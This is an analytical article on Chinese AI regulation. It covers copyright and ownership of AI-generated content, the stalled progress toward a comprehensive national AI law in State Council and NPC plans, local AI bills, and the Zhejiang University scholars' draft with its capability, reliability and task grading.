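For now, developers risk copyright liability when they train models on protected works. The lawyers 叶, 赵 and 陆 (2026), in *AI 纠纷解决（二）*, thought courts would very likely find that loading and storing works for training infringes the right of reproduction. The case law is less clear. *人工智能数据训练的合理使用路径证成* (2025) compared China's Ultraman case, about a Japanese superhero, with the American Westlaw case and found that the courts had reached opposite conclusions on whether training is fair use. The article called for legislation or a judicial interpretation to make the Chinese position predictable.

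The Supreme People's Court did take a position on output. Liu (2026) reported in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* that companies cannot escape copyright liability by pointing out that a machine made the picture. The rights holder must first show that the AI generated the picture and that it is substantially similar to the original work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data and how the model works. This could help illustrators more than the draft's source labels, but only after they have found a close copy and gone to court.

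### Owning AI-assisted work

Article 36 allows copyright or patent protection for AI-generated content that meets the ordinary legal conditions, depending on how much the user contributed to the result. The owner must be a person, a company or another legal entity, so an AI system cannot hold the rights. The rights go to the user unless the user and provider clearly agree otherwise, so a provider could claim them in its terms of service.

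The copyright rule matches a well-known ruling by the Beijing Internet Court, which the court included in its *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of model AI cases. A man surnamed Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a photographic-style portrait of a young woman. He sued a blogger who had cropped out his watermark and used the picture. The court held that the picture qualified for copyright protection because Li had put enough intellectual effort and personal judgement into choosing the model, writing prompts and adjusting the settings. It also noted that the law limits authorship to people and organisations.

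Other courts may still disagree. The Supreme People's Court left the copyright status of AI-generated content open because opinion was too divided, and plans to guide judges through reference cases until there is more agreement. It took a firmer position on inventions, saying that a person who uses AI is the inventor if they made a creative contribution to the invention's substantive features. This test suits patents better than the draft's "final presentation of the content", which works for a picture but has little to do with how an invention such as a new battery works.

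Article 36 requires users who claim copyright or apply for a patent to disclose whether AI mainly generated the content. It does not define "mainly" or specify who should receive the disclosure. Since September 2025, separate rules have required visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content, but a label does not show how much the user contributed. Users also have an incentive to understate the AI's contribution, because their claim to protection depends on their own contribution.

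## Whether China will pass a comprehensive AI law

Courts cannot introduce rules such as the translated draft's presumption of fault or its copyright exception without a statute. In early December 2026 China had no national AI law and no official draft of one. Officials had promised several times that year to speed up "comprehensive" AI legislation, but had not explained what it would contain.

### Three meanings of "an AI law"

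An AI law could be a detailed statute like the translated draft, which covers everything from company duties to fines. It could also be a short framework law that sets out principles, assigns responsibilities to agencies and leaves the rest to other rules. Some people use "AI law" more loosely for the whole set of separate rules on subjects such as algorithms, synthetic media and self-driving cars, many of which China already has in place.

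The official Chinese phrase, 综合性立法 ("comprehensive legislation"), does not show which of these the government wants. 立法 can mean either making laws or the laws themselves, and its form is the same for one law or several.

### What a work plan commits anyone to

The State Council's yearly plan has a preface setting out broader aims and two lists of bills. The first list contains bills the State Council intends to submit to the NPC Standing Committee, along with the ministry or agency drafting each one. The second contains bills it is preparing to submit, with no drafter or date listed.

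The Standing Committee's own plan has three groups: bills already under review, bills due for a first reading, and preparatory projects. For some preparatory projects, including AI, the committee asks the bodies concerned to research and draft legislation, and promises a review only "as circumstances allow".

A bill on the State Council's second list may become law or may stall. The 2023 plan had 34 bills on that list, including a national development planning law, a telecommunications law and an AI law. The planning law moved up to the first list in 2025 and passed in 2026. The telecommunications law was still on the second list in 2026.

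The State Council has never put an AI law on its first list, but some readers mistook the second list for the first. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that a draft "will be submitted" that year, and Akin Gump made the same mistake about the 2024 plan.

The Standing Committee can also consider bills that are not in its annual plan. In August 2026 it gave a second reading to a revised National Defence Mobilisation Law, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* of 25 August 2026. That law was not in the committee's plan for the year, but the revision was on the State Council's first list. Both bodies also allow for urgent bills that the Communist Party's leadership wants, and the Standing Committee's plan mentions "new productive forces", a party term for advanced technology and industry, as one possible subject. An AI bill could therefore appear unannounced,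 but the State Council's first list is the best place to look for one.

### How the draft law left the list

The State Council published its plan for the year on 9 May 2024, with the AI law again on the second list, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024). That July, Wang Hongyu, an official from the Standing Committee's legislative affairs commission, gave a speech on AI legislation at a conference in Beijing.

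The AI law was on neither list in the State Council's 2025 plan. The consultancy Trivium China wrote in *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder". This was an understatement, because the State Council had dropped the bill by name.

Although the cabinet's entry for a particular AI bill disappeared in 2025, the legislature kept a looser commitment to work on AI. The NPC Standing Committee's 2025 plan included projects on "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" among its preparatory work and called for research and drafting.

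Neither plan gives a reason for the change. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told Global Times' Chinese edition (2026) that AI legislation is a problem for the whole world and that lawmakers have to balance regulating the technology with protecting its development. That may explain why the work is slow, but Xu was not commenting on the decision to drop the bill.

### One article in the Cybersecurity Law

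In 2025, lawmakers passed an article of general principles on AI as part of an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law. The Standing Committee had planned the amendment for that year and reviewed the first draft in September. It added the AI article before the second review in October. According to CCTV News (2025), the committee's spokesman Wang Xiang said the article would support basic research, key technologies such as algorithms, and infrastructure. It would also call for better ethical standards, monitoring of risks and stronger safety supervision.

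The episode suggests that lawmakers can agree quickly on a statement of aims. The article, as Wang described it, did not cover harder questions, such as who pays when an AI system injures someone or which agency may stop a launch.

Other AI rules are coming through sector laws. The revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that lawmakers reviewed in August 2026 has a chapter on autonomous vehicles. Cheng Ying, who co-wrote the translated draft, recommended this division of labour in 2024.

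### The promises of 2026

Official language on AI legislation became stronger during 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised only to accelerate research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). On 11 May, the State Council and the Standing Committee published their plans for the year.

In the preface to its plan, the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", in the translation by China IP Law Update (2026). It also promised better legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property, network security and supply chains, and on important uses of AI. But neither the 14 bills on the first list nor the 28 on the second included an AI law. The NPC Standing Committee kept AI among the preparatory projects in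 its 2026 plan, in almost the same words as the year before.

Then, on 31 July, Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), said that the commission would speed up the legislative process for the "AI Law" (人工智能法), as TMTPost (2026) reported. On 3 November another commission official, Wang Ruomeng, spoke of "foundational, comprehensive" legislation that would form the "four beams and eight pillars" of AI law, a Chinese expression for the main structure of a building. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the statement and noted that China still had no unified national AI law.

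| Date | Body | Position on an AI law |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | State Council | Preparing to submit a draft |
| May 2024 | State Council | Preparing to submit a draft |
| 2025 | State Council | On neither list of bills |
| 2025 | NPC Standing Committee | Research and drafting; review as circumstances allow |
| May 2026 | State Council | Speed up comprehensive legislation; on neither list of bills |
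| May 2026 | NPC Standing Committee | Research and drafting; review as circumstances allow |
| July 2026 | Planning commission | Speed up the "AI Law" |
| November 2026 | Planning commission | Speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation |

The government now talks about an AI law with more urgency than in 2023, but the bill had a firmer place in the plans then. The AI entry in the Standing Committee's 2026 plan guarantees little. The same line of the plan also names cyberbullying, and the internet regulator published a draft law on that subject on 29 July, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026), but no draft on AI followed.

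The Standing Committee closed its 25th session on 6 November 2026. Xinhua's *Roundup* of the same day reported that members ratified an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and adopted several laws, none of them on AI.

### The case for separate rules first

Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the CASS Institute of Law, set out the case for waiting to pass a comprehensive law in an interview with Legal Daily, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). China has used small, quickly written rules to deal with problems such as abuse of facial recognition, and Zhi thinks they work. Zhi also argues that industries use AI so differently that separate rules can be more precise, while a single law for all of them could end up too vague. Meanwhile, court cases, local laws and pilot schemes provide experience for a unified law later.

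Zhi named three conditions for that law. Lawmakers need to understand:

- how AI itself develops and changes;
- how industries use it in practice, so that they know what to regulate and how strictly;
- how the existing rules and supervision are working.

These are sensible things to know before writing a statute, but Zhi gave no test for when lawmakers know enough. The first condition is especially awkward because AI is changing so fast that someone could say every year that its development is not yet understood.

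Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years also include matters that small rules cannot easily settle, such as the lawful use of training data, the ownership of data, and the division of responsibility between developers, providers and users. Zhi also wants to move the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment to a higher legal rank. A ministry cannot rewrite the Copyright Law or the Civil Code on its own, so the legislature has work to do even if it follows Zhi's advice. But it could amend those statutes one at a time, as it is doing with road traffic law, so these gaps do not prove that China needs a single AI law.

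Piecemeal rules also cause problems for companies. According to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026), businesses have complained of repeated compliance work and too many procedures before launch, and small firms find the burden heavy. A single statute could merge overlapping duties, but it could also add another layer of rules if lawmakers left the old ones in place.

### What local laws can test

Shenzhen and Shanghai passed China's first local AI laws in 2022. By mid-October 2026, Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had AI bills in their first round of review, and Guangzhou was preparing for a third reading. Guangdong province and Hangzhou had published drafts for comment. The state news magazine Liaowang (2026), in *AI立法地方探路*, described this local lawmaking as path-finding for national legislation.

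Wen Yuheng, a scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told the magazine that the new bills differ from those of 2022 because large models were not yet in the public eye then and cities mainly wanted to get an industry started. Now that people feel AI's effects on work, education and daily life, Wen said, keeping it under human control has become more urgent. The same concerns may help explain the renewed interest in a national law.

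The bills have a good deal in common. They gather existing duties, such as safety assessments, ethics reviews and content labels, into one text and sort AI by risk. Shenzhen and Shanghai require an assessment before launch for high-risk uses, and disclosure followed by later checks for the rest, and the new bills continue this approach. Some go further:

- Jiangsu's bill would give people a right to an understandable explanation of algorithmic decisions that may affect them in public administration, health care, finance and justice.
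- Hangzhou's bill would act against employers who use AI as a pretext for malicious layoffs, and has a chapter on open source.
- Nanjing's and Hangzhou's bills would let companies try out new technology within set limits when the risks are uncertain.

Zhang Linghan, who led work on the translated draft, welcomed the local bills in the same article, saying that they explored a path for national laws and regulations and that their results were worth looking forward to. It is unclear from this comment whether Zhang still prefers one detailed statute.

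Local laws have two weaknesses as a test of national legislation. Most of the new texts are still bills, so nobody can yet judge their results. The experts and local officials whom Liaowang interviewed also said that liability, citizens' rights and rules that cross provincial borders need national legislation, and they wanted national rules on training data and intellectual property. Lawmakers can learn from local laws whether a risk assessment is workable, but not what happens when the burden of proof shifts to the provider, which is among the things they would most want to know before enacting a provision like Article 85 of the translated draft.

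### A law about who decides

Dai Xin, vice-dean of Peking University Law School, took part in the same interview as Zhi and wanted legislation to focus on a two-layer framework. One layer would guide or require everyone in the AI industry to take certain social values and rights into account. The other would state who has the power to decide each kind of question and by what procedure. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) combined the two scholars' answers in English without attributing them, so readers cannot tell that the scholars emphasized different things.

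Dai's approach has an advantage when technology changes quickly, because a rule that assigns a particular kind of model to one regulator can last much longer than a rule about the model itself, which may be out of date in two years. The approach would also address a weakness of the translated draft, which gives the job of coordinating regulators to a body without naming its members.

A framework of this kind would do less for someone harmed by AI. A patient given the wrong dose would know which agency to complain to, but would still depend on other laws for compensation. Dividing powers is also politically difficult, because some agencies would have to give up work they now do. Legislators might find it easier to agree on values and put off dividing powers, but the result would be much like the article they have already added to the Cybersecurity Law.

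### The Zhejiang University draft

Sun Xiaoxia, who heads Zhejiang University's Digital Rule of Law Institute, thinks China's scattered rules lack a principle to connect their values with their regulatory tools. Sun argued to Red Star News (2026), in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布*, that the move to comprehensive legislation will remain stuck without one. Sun's team published its own scholars' draft on 24 September 2026. It has 99 articles in eight chapters, cut from 174 over nearly half a year and five rounds of revision.

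The draft assumes that AI, however powerful, is dangerous when its capability, reliability and task do not match. It grades each of the three separately.

| | What the assessment considers | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Autonomy, access to tools, reach of decisions, ability to keep running and to change its surroundings | Assisted processing, limited automation, high automation, autonomous execution |
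| Reliability ("cognitive maturity") | Accuracy, robustness, detection of errors, explainability, security, human takeover | Basic, moderate, fairly high, highly controlled |
| Task | Rights at stake, likelihood and severity of harm, number of people, reversibility, access to remedies | Low, moderate or high impact |

The hospital triage software's task would count as high-impact because the draft presumes this for anything that concerns life and health. If a nurse confirms every ranking, the software has limited capability. If the hospital lets it send patients to wards by itself, its capability rises but its accuracy stays the same. The match may then fail, and the hospital would have to improve the software or give it less to do. The translated draft would probably treat both versions as critical AI.

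The draft would require an assessment for each version, use and environment, and a new one when the system or its task changes. This is an improvement on a fixed list of categories, particularly for AI agents, which can take many steps without a person's approval. Sun pointed out that a system poorly matched to its task need not be scrapped if it can do simpler work safely.

The theory fits misuse less well, because a model that reliably helps a criminal write convincing scam messages is well matched to its task. The draft handles the worst cases by banning some uses outright, whatever the grades, but that is a separate principle. The grading would also be difficult in practice. Three scales with four, four and three grades produce 48 combinations. Sun acknowledged that the team still has to work out how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a mismatch and how the results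 would affect liability. A company would need those answers before it could follow the law.

### What scholars' drafts do now

Scholars have no official text to comment on, so they are still proposing competing drafts. The Zhejiang draft joins those from Zhang's group, the CASS team and Nanjing University, and its drafters plan further versions. They visited more than 20 AI and internet companies and exchanged views with government ministries, but the published account does not show whether any ministry adopted their ideas.

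The team researched two local bills for Hangzhou while writing its national draft, which gave it a more direct way to shape law. One of the bills was on the AI industry. Dong Yulan, an official at Hangzhou's planning commission, told Liaowang that supervision should depend on the use, the system's level of intelligence and a prior risk assessment. That is close to the Zhejiang approach, although neither Dong nor Sun said that one had borrowed from the other. Scholars who want to see an idea tried in law may now have a better chance in a city like Hangzhou than in Beijing.

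### What kind of law, and when

China will probably pass a comprehensive AI law eventually, and a framework law looks more likely than a detailed code. In the November statement, Wang Ruomeng promised foundational legislation and separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. The separate legislation would be largely unnecessary if the main law fully covered those subjects. The local bills and the road traffic revision also suggest that other legislation will contain much of the detail.

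The timing is harder to predict. The clearest sign of progress would be an AI bill with a named drafter on the first list of the State Council's 2027 plan. The State Council published its last four plans in May or June. The Personal Information Protection Law took ten months from its first official draft to its passage, and an AI law that divides powers between agencies could easily take longer. The current legislature's term ends in 2028, according to NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows its work. A bill would probably have to reach the Standing Committee during 2027 for this legislature to pass it.
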